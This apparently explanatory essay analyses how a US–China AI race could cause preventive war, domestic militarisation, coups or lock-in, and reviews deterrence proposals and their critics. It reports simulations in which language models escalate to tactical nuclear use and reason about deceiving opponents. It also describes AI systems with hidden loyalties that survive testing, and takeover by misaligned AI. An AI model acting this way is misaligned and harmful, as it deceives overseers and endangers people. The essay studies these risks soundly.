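The MAIM proposal includes measures to make sabotage less likely to lead to war. Governments would discuss what they consider intolerable, accept some inspection of each other's data centres, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that they alarmed a rival. Delaney adds that a government that wanted MAIM to work could build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

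### Can a rival see the danger in time?

Deterrence works only if each side can tell when the other has gone too far. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast AI with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable and detectable by radar and satellites. A developer might hide a data centre underground or spread its training across many sites. Even if a rival can see the building, judging what the AI inside can do is at least as hard for the rival as for a treaty inspector. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal allows.

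When governments tell AI companies to protect their model weights from foreign spies, which is sensible for other reasons, they make it harder for a nervous rival to reassure itself. Barnett and Scher note that the projects would have to be secure enough to keep AI away from terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. It is doubtful that any level of security achieves both.

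Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand them. David Abecassis calls this circular in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). A government can't credibly threaten to punish dangerous AI work it can't detect, but it needs that threat to get the inspections that would let it detect the work. To get inspections anyway, it might have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks much more like blackmail.

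Abecassis also doubts that anyone can draw a clear red line for triggering a response. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, so a line that blocks dangerous research might block commercial products too. Developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they often find ways to improve it after training. A country could cross the line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Something like this may already be happening, since Claude took over most of Anthropic's code-writing without any obvious moment for a foreign government to object.

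*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably send more if it knew that NATO never would.

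Vague threats can work, but the examples cited for this involve events that everyone can see. If the power goes out across a country or a jet crosses a border, both sides know something serious has happened and can argue about what it justifies. When AI takes over a laboratory's research one task at a time, the two sides may not even agree that anything has happened.

Abecassis finds it plausible that an intelligence recursion would be over before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years. A takeoff could be called fast on either timeline. If it took only days, a rival that wanted to stop it would have to attack beforehand, on suspicion.

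### Can sabotage stop a project?

Even a government that noticed a rival's takeoff in time might not be able to do much about it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so if someone corrupts the training, they can return to an earlier copy. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have hit. In role-playing exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them, though he admits the sample is small.

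Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are much more vulnerable than this suggests. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they use so much power and give off so much heat. Security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Delaney adds that China could claim to have planted malicious code in American models. Even if the claim were false, American commanders might hesitate to trust those models in a war.

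Both sides could be right about sabotage, because delaying a project is much easier than ending it. Whether a delay is enough depends on the size of the lead. If China is about six months behind, a six-month delay would let it catch up. China would then have less reason to attack again, but the United States would have more reason to attack.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a more basic objection. A government that stops its programme because of the threat of sabotage loses what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of ending a project, a government that carries on still has a 20 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence, while one that gives up has none. If losing the project is the only penalty, the threat gives a government no reason to stop, except to save money.

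In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could be useful even if a determined government raced anyway. The threat of sabotage would force it to spend money on defences, which would slow its research, and might lead it to use less dangerous methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions. They also doubt that a government would keep racing once it saw what its rivals were prepared to do to stop it.

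This reply answers the objection only by adding a further penalty. To deter a government that thinks superintelligence would make it permanently secure, a rival would probably have to threaten something worse than the loss of a data centre. Abecassis draws the same conclusion. He calls threats to make a project fail "denial" and threats to inflict wider harm "punishment", and notes that punishment generally carries a greater risk of escalation. Relying more on punishment would therefore make MAIM more like the war it is supposed to prevent.

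Such threats may not be believable either. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Most people also regard training an AI as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous, so other countries would probably blame China for starting the conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such attitudes to change as governments understand superintelligence better, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But people changed their minds only after atomic bombs were used on two cities, and a fast takeoff might not leave time for a similar change.

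Another danger is that the less aggressive ways of stopping a rival could disappear first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who regard deterrence as promising overall, warn that better AI surveillance could make covert sabotage impossible. If AI projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, countries could threaten them only with missiles, and they think the situation would then be dangerously unstable. A country that saw this coming would have a reason to sabotage its rival early, while it still could do so covertly.

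Hendrycks and Khoja respond to many of these criticisms by saying that the dangers come from the race and would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM. This is a fair point. They argue that governments will consider sabotage anyway, so it's better for them to have discussed it first. They also acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could neither steal nor sabotage its rivals' work.

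Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world that relies on threats of sabotage and in one with a US National Project. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower under threats of sabotage, because the threats might slow everyone down. MAIM may therefore be a reasonable choice for someone who fears misaligned AI more than war, but a poor one for someone who thinks the AI will obey.

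Other researchers want to rely less on threats to AI projects. Abecassis would move the red lines much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in one place, which are easier to observe than research. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on withstanding a rival's AI advances, whatever their pace, and on keeping its options open. A country that believes it could survive being second has less reason to attack. In the worked case, resilience raises q, the chance of winning later. With a war cost of 0.2, raising q from 5 per cent to just over 42 per cent would be enough to keep the peace.

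### Could faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps takes a very different view in her chapter of the collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. The longer this lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress toward AGI that rivals could observe might be safer than slow progress in secret.

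Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent wars. A government considering a blockade might use AGI to simulate how the other side would interpret the move and what might happen next. If rival governments used compatible simulations, they might at least agree on which actions were likely to cause a war. They would have to share some of their assumptions and methods, but not their most secret systems.

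Her argument depends on moderate openness. Governments would have to see how rivals' models performed on tests and roughly how much computing power they used. She recognises that a country could be at a disadvantage if it reveals this while its rival hides it, and that China might prefer secrecy. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that fast competition makes companies and countries cut corners, and a government in such a hurry is unlikely to become more open.

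Kreps's argument addresses only one of Fearon's two explanations for war. Better information would help if governments might otherwise fight because each overestimated its own strength, but it would not solve the commitment problem. In the worked case, the declining state attacks even though it knows all the numbers exactly, and a reliable simulation showing that it would be helpless in a year could make an attack more likely.

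Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and she wanted to shorten the uncertain period before it. The military race scenario instead concerns how quickly AI improves after AGI arrives. The world could reach AGI soon and then have a slow takeoff, which would reduce the uncertainty she worries about without producing a sudden shift in power.

### Why Taiwan matters

A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and the United States might defend. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

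If China were falling behind, it could target Taiwan instead of American data centres. If a blockade or invasion stopped Taiwan's chip exports, American companies would soon struggle to expand their data centres. China would lose Taiwanese chips too, but export controls already limit its access to the best ones, so it might lose less. With a blockade, China could therefore slow American AI without attacking the United States directly, and could present the blockade as part of an old territorial dispute.

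A blockade would be a poor way to stop a takeoff already under way. The United States would keep the chips it had installed, and a software intelligence explosion could continue on those for some time. To have much effect, a blockade would have to start a year or more before the takeoff, when China would be much less sure that one was coming.

A war over Taiwan that began for reasons unrelated to AI could also spread to AI systems. Delaney points out that attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting. AI systems that help to run the war would be obvious military targets. A commander might destroy a data centre only to disrupt enemy drones, but the other government might think the attack was meant to interfere with its superintelligence.

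### Less time to decide

AI could make any of these crises harder to manage by speeding up the fighting. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a president may have only a few minutes to decide how to respond. If AI helps the enemy disable communications or choose targets faster, the president may have even less time. Leaders who fear a disarming strike may also put their forces on higher alert, which would make a false alarm more likely to cause a launch.

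Rendall and colleagues worry that some governments will respond by letting AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised not to, but a weaker state losing ground might find automation attractive because it would make retaliation seem certain. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" so that its missiles could launch even if an attack had killed its leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker would still have had to take part in the launch.

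Leaders have less need to launch on the first warning if they know that an automated system will retaliate whatever happens to them. But automation reduces the danger only if the system never mistakes something else for an attack. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. A system programmed to rely on its sensors might have classified it as a real attack.

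Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might make more rational decisions than frightened people do. They worry that its abilities improve unevenly, so it could track missiles very well and still miss something a person would notice at once. An enemy might also manipulate it. Keeping a person in charge doesn't remove these problems if that person has three minutes to check a recommendation based on more data than anyone could read.

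AI could also lead governments to misjudge their own strength. A country might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had hacked its weapons, while the enemy felt confident of winning because of the hack. Rendall and colleagues warn that third parties could add to the confusion with convincing fakes. For example, a terrorist group might circulate a fake audio recording of a general ordering an attack.

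### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to learn how AI would behave in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns and chose among actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Some simulations began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

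All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they often built up their weapons even when the simulation began peacefully. They rarely used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. This suggests that a developer's training choices can greatly affect how violently a model acts, but these models are now several generations old.

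In a more recent set of experiments, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne ran 21 crisis games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave its opponent what it wanted, even when losing badly.

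The models' reasoning about deception and their opponents' beliefs was sophisticated, but threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. If governments relying on AI advice responded to threats in the same way, a strategy such as MAIM would be very dangerous, because it depends on the other side backing down early.

These results don't show that AI would start a nuclear war. There were only twenty-one games, and the models played against each other rather than against people or alongside human advisers. They may have treated the crisis as a game in which a nuclear strike kills nobody. The list of options and the wording of the instructions could also have pushed them towards escalation. Companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

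In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when there was no fixed end, but became much more aggressive when the game had a known final turn and it was predictably going to lose unless something changed. The commitment problem affects a declining state in roughly the same way. An AI adviser that reasoned like this might recommend an attack in November if a rival was expected to have superintelligence by December.

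## How military competition could override other social aims

A race between great powers can do serious damage at home even if neither side attacks. A government that expects to lose its independence next year if it falls behind has a reason to divert electricity from homes to data centres, stop scientists from publishing and treat a labour strike as sabotage. It may sincerely intend these steps to be temporary.

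### The garrison state

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell imagined a society that makes such measures permanent, with "specialists on violence" replacing business people as the most powerful group. He thought this future was probable but not inevitable. Governments had often given soldiers enormous power in emergencies, but he knew of no modern industrial country where military rule had become lasting and accepted.

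Lasswell expected the soldiers running a garrison state to become skilled managers, because an officer who judges everything by how much it adds to fighting strength has to understand factories, hiring and public relations. Such a state might therefore look quite civilian. In an AI race, its most powerful officials could be the people who allocate chips and electricity, some of whom might never have served in the military.

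Lasswell's garrison state might look democratic. He expected plebiscites to replace elections, so that people would show unanimous support instead of forming and expressing opinions. If a legislature survived, it would meet briefly each year to approve what the leaders had already decided. Churches, unions and clubs would answer to the government, and the rulers would go on speaking in the name of the people.

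The rulers would hold down the production of consumer goods and use war scares to persuade people to accept this. Scares lose their effect if no war follows, so Lasswell thought the rulers might eventually want some real bloodshed. But the rulers would be comfortable, and he thought they might prefer ceremonies to a war that forced them to share their wealth.

Lasswell thought the rulers would have to narrow the gaps in income to keep people willing to work and fight, because bombers put everyone in danger and a resentful worker can easily jam an assembly line. He made an exception for unskilled labourers. Machines had already made them less useful in factories, and he expected the same to happen in war. The rulers would then have little reason to treat them well, and might put them in forced labour gangs. If AI replaced most workers and soldiers, most of the population could end up in the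 same position.

### Why peaceful leaders might go along

A country can come to put military strength ahead of its other aims even if its leaders don't admire soldiers. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe used the term "military–economic adaptationism" for the idea that military and economic competition limits how technologies and societies can develop. A country may prefer short working hours and a small army, but if its neighbour works longer and arms itself, the country has to do the same, find a protector or risk defeat.

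In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly argues that before the twentieth century, a European state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear, and large wars usually left fewer states than had entered them. Other states survived by imitation, as when Peter the Great rebuilt Russia on Dutch models.

Dafoe's argument explains broad trends better than individual decisions. Competition can help explain why every major army adopted firearms, but an army choosing between two similar rifles has plenty of freedom. The argument therefore doesn't show that any particular government has to sacrifice its social aims to military competition.

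A takeoff lasting months would also be too short for rivalry to eliminate weak states through defeat. Leaders would instead copy policies they expected to help them win, perhaps before anyone knew whether those policies worked. If Washington cut off civilian access to the best chips, Beijing might do the same on the assumption that Washington had a good reason. A short race would also make long-term damage harder to notice. A government that closed half its university departments to free up researchers for AI would notice little harm in the first ten months, even though it might be much weaker a decade later.

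### What rulers needed from their people

Tilly compares governments to protection rackets because they often charge people for protection against dangers the governments themselves helped create. An AI race would fit this description well, since each government would ask its citizens to pay for protection from a rival that was arming partly out of fear of that government.

European rulers could not simply take the taxes, soldiers, food and credit they needed. When ordinary people resisted vigorously, the authorities made concessions, including guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. Resistance achieved most when it had powerful allies. For example, the English Revolution of 1640 changed political institutions far more than any of the Tudor rebellions because the gentry opposed Charles I.

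Tilly contrasts this with many states that became independent in the twentieth century. They got much of their military equipment and expertise from abroad, so their armies were not shaped by the same bargaining with the people who paid for them. Such an army could overshadow every other organisation in the country. A government with obedient military AI might be in a similar position, because its power would depend very little on its people's cooperation.

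Some later history fits Tilly's account. Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, after a war that had required millions of them to fight or work in arms factories. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote. But campaigners had been demanding votes for women long before 1914, so the war was at most one cause. An army's need for people also doesn't always make a society freer. Prussia's effort to match the armies of larger neighbours militarised much of German life. Elections can also continue without a draft, as they did in the United States after 1973.

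Tilly says his essay contains "no evidence worthy of the name" and only sets out an argument based on his historical work. The essay therefore supports the claim that dependence on the public helped to produce rights better than it supports the claim that rights would vanish without that dependence.

### When AI replaces workers and soldiers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar argument to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well both because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because neither can function without people. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of it. Even the cruellest governments have depended on human work, so those that failed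 to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

If AI does most of the work, people lose their wages and the leverage they get from being able to stop working. The US government now gets most of its revenue from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if most of it came from taxes on AI profits instead, the government would have little incentive to make sure that citizens were represented.

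Tilly borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane in which a prince needs 50 million pounds to hold off his enemies and control his subjects. He collects 75 million in taxes and keeps the remaining 25 million. If AI cut his costs to 20 million while revenue stayed the same, he would keep 55 million. If the revenue also came from a few AI companies, he would have to keep those companies happy, but not necessarily anyone else.

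In a series of essays published in 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a related danger the "intelligence curse". They compare it to the resource curse, which affects some countries that depend on oil or minerals. A government that can sell oil has less need for an educated, productive population, so it may invest less in its people and find it easier to ignore them. AI could give governments and companies a similar source of income.

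Norway is rich in oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries, so the resource curse isn't inevitable. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the order of events matters. Countries that are already democratic might be able to tax AI companies and share the money widely, but they would have much less time to set this up in an eight-month takeoff than in one lasting several decades.

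People could lose influence without becoming poorer. An economy that produces 100 units a year and spends 3 on the military has 97 left for civilian use. If AI raises output to 500 and 80 per cent of that goes to the military race, civilian use rises to 100. People are slightly better off on average, but nearly all of the growth has gone into weapons and data centres. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for the general condition in which people keep their living standards but lose their say over what the economy is for. In a worse case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many can no longer afford necessities.

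Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose control to AI through ordinary commerce, even without a fast takeoff or a military race, because firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. A military race would add a reason to automate faster and to overrule anyone who objected.

People might not lose their influence this smoothly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled when AI could do half of all jobs, the people doing the other half could still strike. Those who lost their jobs would still have votes, which they might use against the companies that replaced them.

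Armies would automate more slowly than offices. An AI can take over a planning department's paperwork as soon as the software is good enough, but a country needs factories and years of work to replace half a million soldiers with robots. During a takeoff of a few months, a government would probably still depend on human soldiers, even if it expected to replace them soon. This dependence would protect people only if the soldiers realised that they had influence and used it before they lost it.

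### What a race could change at home

The share of a country's output that goes to the military roughly measures how far war has displaced other aims. The American share rose from below 2 per cent in 1940 to about 37 per cent in 1944, then fell sharply after the war. It reached about 14 per cent in 1953, during the Korean War, about 9 per cent in 1968, during the Vietnam War, and about 6 per cent in the mid-1980s. In the early 2020s it was about 3 per cent.

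These figures show that a country can mobilise on an enormous scale and then largely stop. They also fit a pattern Tilly describes, in which spending jumps during a war and never quite falls back to its old level. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income. After wartime increases like this, peacetime taxes generally stay higher than they were before the war. The American military has likewise taken a larger share of output ever since the Second World War than it did in 1940.

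The federal government's AI budgets are still tiny compared with these totals. In a race, the first large shift toward military use might happen without Congress voting to spend any more, because the government could order cloud companies to give military work priority on chips that private investors had paid for. Hospitals and universities would then be able to rent less computing power, no matter how much they offered to pay.

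Research laboratories would stop publishing results that a rival could use, and the government would decide which experiments justified the electricity they used. Some of this happened in the Manhattan Project, which was so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Such secrecy would make it very hard for outside researchers to check whether a military AI was safe, or for legislators to judge whether the rival was as close as officials claimed.

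Democracies can survive huge military spending and still violate civil liberties. The United States held a presidential election in 1944, at the height of its mobilisation, but two years earlier it had imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens. In an AI race, a government might suspect foreign-born engineers or anyone who campaigned for a pause. AI would also let it read everyone's messages, which no wartime government has had enough staff to do.

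Elections might continue but matter less. Britain put off its general election until 1945 because of the Second World War, and a government in an AI race could ask for a similar delay, though it might not need one, because a ten-month takeoff could begin and end between two elections. Voters then couldn't judge the government's decisions until they were irreversible. If an election did fall during the race, the most important facts would probably be secret. The vote might then be closer to what Lasswell called a plebiscite than to an election, because voters who can't find out what the choice is can do little more than show support.

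### Why the United States did not become a garrison state

The Cold War is the best test of Lasswell's prediction, because it lasted over 40 years and both sides feared destruction. Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) examines how the American government raised money and soldiers and directed arms production, military research and supporting industries. It concentrates on the years from 1945 to about 1961, when the main institutions took shape. In each area, Friedberg found that officials had seriously considered alternatives that would have required a stronger and more intrusive state. President Truman, for instance, repeatedly asked Congress for universal military training and never got it.

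Friedberg gives three main reasons for American restraint. American institutions divide power, especially between the president and Congress, so it is hard to build anything highly centralised. Groups with an interest in lower taxes or less regulation resisted. Many Americans, including some of the most senior officials, also sincerely believed that the state should have limits. He thinks this restraint helped the United States win, because it kept the economy inventive and people willing to support a long contest.

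Some historians think the United States did become a garrison state. The Claremont Review of Books describes this as the common view among academics and names Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron* as an influential example. Friedberg accepts that the state grew a great deal, but says this account is incomplete because it could have grown much more. The disagreement is partly about whether to compare the Cold War state with the American government of 1930, which was much smaller, or with the Soviet government, which was much more intrusive.

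The political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested another explanation, that nuclear weapons gave the United States the world's most formidable military without requiring a powerful government to organise millions of soldiers. Friedberg replies that the United States could have responded to nuclear weapons in several ways, and that the Soviet Union, which also had them, built a far more controlling state. Nuclear weapons therefore don't determine how a society turns out, but they may still have made restraint easier. That would matter in an AI race, because leaders who believed that AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless could no longer rely on them for security and would face more pressure to mobilise all their other resources.

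### Which restraints would survive a takeoff of months?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the events of the last century happen ten times as fast. The Second World War would last about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. If people and institutions didn't speed up too, it would be as though everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In a fast takeoff, legislators and judges would have to restrain the government under roughly these conditions.

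Courts can act quickly in an emergency, but they take much longer to settle a case. After Anthropic filed lawsuits against the Pentagon in March 2026, judges issued temporary rulings within weeks. Fuller decisions came only in August and September, and the company was still seeking a rehearing in November. The question in dispute was much simpler than who should control a superintelligence. In an eight-month takeoff, a temporary order might delay a particular step, but the government would probably make most of the important decisions before a court gave a final ruling on any of them.

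Congress had influence in the early Cold War partly because presidents had to ask it for taxes and conscripts. A president in an AI race might need much less from Congress, because private companies have already built many of the data centres and AI systems don't require a draft. Congress could still refuse to let the government take over a company, and could cut off money for a project it knew about. But it would have fewer opportunities to refuse if the president could rely mostly on contracts and existing emergency powers.

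Business interests might hold out longer against military priorities. The leading AI companies are rich, have good lawyers and own things the government needs. Tilly's history suggests that rulers make concessions to whoever can supply the means of war. In an AI race, that would mean these companies more than the public. They might use their influence to protect their profits and independence, but they could also decide that they benefit from secrecy and a guaranteed customer.

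Officials' beliefs about the limits of power can restrain a government even during a fast takeoff. An official who thinks the government has no right to spy on its critics can immediately refuse to take part. President Eisenhower, a former general, resisted demands for much larger military budgets because he believed they would damage the country. But this restraint depends on who holds office, and a president can replace officials who refuse. It would also weaken as AI systems took over officials' work, unless developers built similar limits into the systems.

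A slow takeoff would leave more of Friedberg's restraints intact than a fast one. In a fast takeoff, the most reliable restraints would probably be companies' self-interest and the beliefs of a few people in charge, which is much less protection than the United States had in 1950.

### A stand-off, a victor or a coup

If neither country gains a decisive strategic advantage, the race could settle into a stand-off. Each government would have obedient AI and a dangerous enemy, and could cite the threat whenever citizens asked for their old freedoms back. Lasswell's account suggests that this arrangement might be unstable, because war scares lose their effect if nothing happens. A surviving rival can also shelter dissidents and show people another way to live. And a government that wasted too much on weapons might fall behind, as the Soviet Union did.

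If one country won, its government would no longer have to compete and could demobilise. The United States cut its military spending sharply after 1945, when it had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But the government then still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and the soldiers wanted to go home. A victor with obedient AI might need none of them, so a return to normal life would depend largely on what its leaders wanted. They might also claim that new enemies were hiding at home.

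The government might not control the victor's AI. Katzke and Futerman mention that a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment might control it instead, and they warn that such an AI could also overpower domestic rivals. Even a fairly small group that controlled it could have a good chance of carrying out a coup.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always required many people to do things like occupy television stations, arrest ministers and keep the electricity on, and they fail when too many of these people refuse. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If AI could do these jobs, plotters would not need to persuade anyone.

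Davidson and his co-authors describe three main ways AI could make a coup easier. An army could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, who could then use them against the constitution. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that survived testing, then wait for the military to adopt them. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover or hack into others' weapons.

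A race would make all three easier. A president who wants faster decisions has a reason to remove people from the chain of command. Hurried testing is less likely to find an AI's secret loyalty. And a secret national project gives a few people exclusive access to the best AI as a matter of policy.

Some precautions against a coup using AI are fairly simple. The military could buy AI from several competing companies and keep any one person from commanding all of it. Developers could let outsiders check how they trained a model and could build systems that refuse to help with a coup. But a defence ministry in a race may see refusals and divided control as weaknesses.

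The danger of a coup is probably greatest some time after the takeoff begins. As long as human soldiers guard most bases and fly most aircraft, plotters need at least some of them to cooperate or stay out of the way. Hacking and planning alone might let plotters paralyse a government for a few days, but holding a large country would be harder. Once robots make up much of the army, a coup would need far fewer people.

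### How lock-in would work

Lock-in requires only that a regime's chance of losing power in any given year become very small, not zero. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has even odds of lasting about 34 years. At 0.01 per cent, it has even odds of lasting nearly 7,000 years. Obedient AI could reduce the chance by removing many of the usual causes of collapse.

| What often brings a regime down | How obedient AI could prevent it | What might still go wrong for the regime |
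|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies and the heirs quarrel | AI systems go on carrying out the dead ruler's instructions | The heirs disagree about what the instructions mean |
| Soldiers and officials change sides | AI systems do their jobs and stay loyal | Technicians sabotage the systems while these still need human maintenance |
| People strike or refuse to pay taxes | AI does the work and produces the revenue | Owners of mines, power stations or chip factories refuse to cooperate |
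| A foreign rival defeats it or does visibly better | The regime has already disarmed every rival | One rival has survived, or has hidden weapons |
| Younger people reject the old beliefs | AI watches conversations and tailors propaganda to each person | The rulers' own children change their minds |

The first row matters most for lock-in over centuries. Dictatorships usually change when the dictator dies, because even a chosen successor has different ideas. Stalin's successors, for example, denounced him within three years of his death. An AI could preserve a ruler's instructions exactly by keeping many copies and comparing them to detect damage or tampering.

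Preserving its founders' instructions perfectly could become a problem for the regime. Instructions written in 2030 won't cover everything that happens by 2130, so someone or something has to interpret them. If the rulers let a person revise the instructions, people can compete for that position and use it to change the system. If they allow no revisions, the system may respond disastrously to an event that nobody foresaw. A lasting regime would probably need an AI that could apply its founders' values to new situations without changing them, and nobody knows how to build one reliably.

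The rulers could also give up some of their power. Some members of a ruling committee might dislike what they helped to create, and a ruler who no longer fears foreign enemies may become more generous. But everyone else would still depend on the rulers' goodwill. Katzke and Futerman suggest that if an AI were too powerful to limit effectively, the best outcome might be "enlightened despotism".

Opponents would have far more options before the regime was secure than after. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the most important parts of the chip industry across several democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many groups. A party that already expects to win has much less reason to sign an agreement to share power, and the paper argues that such agreements are possible only before an intelligence explosion, while nobody knows who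 will come out ahead.

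## How this catastrophe differs from one caused by misaligned AI

A race between great powers could end in catastrophe whether the AI is obedient or misaligned. The difference matters for policy because some of the work that keeps AI under control could also make it more useful to a tyrant.

### Accidents, misuse and structural risks

People who write about AI policy often divide the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, an AI behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse is when someone uses AI unethically, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this division leaves out structural risks, which arise when a technology changes people's incentives so much that even competent, well-meaning leaders make dangerous choices.

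The European railway system before the First World War may have contributed to a catastrophe even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Train schedules depended on each other so closely that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Some scholars think this helped to start and widen a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty, though others dispute how much the railways mattered.

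One way to tell these risks apart is to imagine changing one person's behaviour. The harm was an accident if a more careful engineer would have prevented it, and misuse if stopping one malicious user would have. A risk is structural if it would be much the same whoever was in charge. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

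A preventive war over AI is mainly a structural catastrophe by this test. A calmer president might delay it, but the next one would face the same shift in power and the same rival who can't credibly promise restraint. AI could cause a nuclear war without taking part in the fighting, by making governments fear for their deterrents. If one side wins and its leaders use obedient AI to subjugate everyone else, the catastrophe becomes one of misuse, because different leaders could have chosen differently.

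A takeover by misaligned AI looks more like an accident, but accidents can also have structural causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone even though it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. Similarly, an AI laboratory might know how to test for hidden goals but skip the test because a rival was only two months behind.

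### Other ways to classify the scenario

Kilian and colleagues add a class called agential risk, which covers AI agents that work out their own strategies and may pursue the wrong goals. This separates misaligned AI from ordinary malfunctions, such as a targeting system that fails in fog.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, instead sort large-scale harms by who is responsible and what they intended. They ask up to five questions about the people who created the AI:

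1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for it? If not, the problem is diffuse responsibility.
2. Did the group expect the AI to have a major effect on society? If not, the effect was "bigger than expected".
3. Did it expect a substantial risk? If not, the result was "worse than expected".
4. Did it intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, the group showed wilful indifference.
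5. Was it acting for a state? If not, the harm is criminal weaponisation, and if so, it is state weaponisation.

State weaponisation covers AI that governments use in war, civil war or law enforcement, so the military race scenario seems to belong there. But if a government builds AI only to deter an attack, knowing that this may provoke its rival, the case is closer to wilful indifference. And if two countries' automated defences trigger each other, no single group may be accountable. Critch and Russell's example of diffuse responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when many companies' trading programs interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market in minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards, which they couldn't do after a missile exchange.

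None of the five questions concerns whether the AI obeyed. If an army built an AI to kill enemy soldiers and the AI attacked the army, the case would still count as state weaponisation, because the AI's creators intended it to harm someone. The classification is therefore more useful for assigning blame than for judging whether better control of the AI would have helped.

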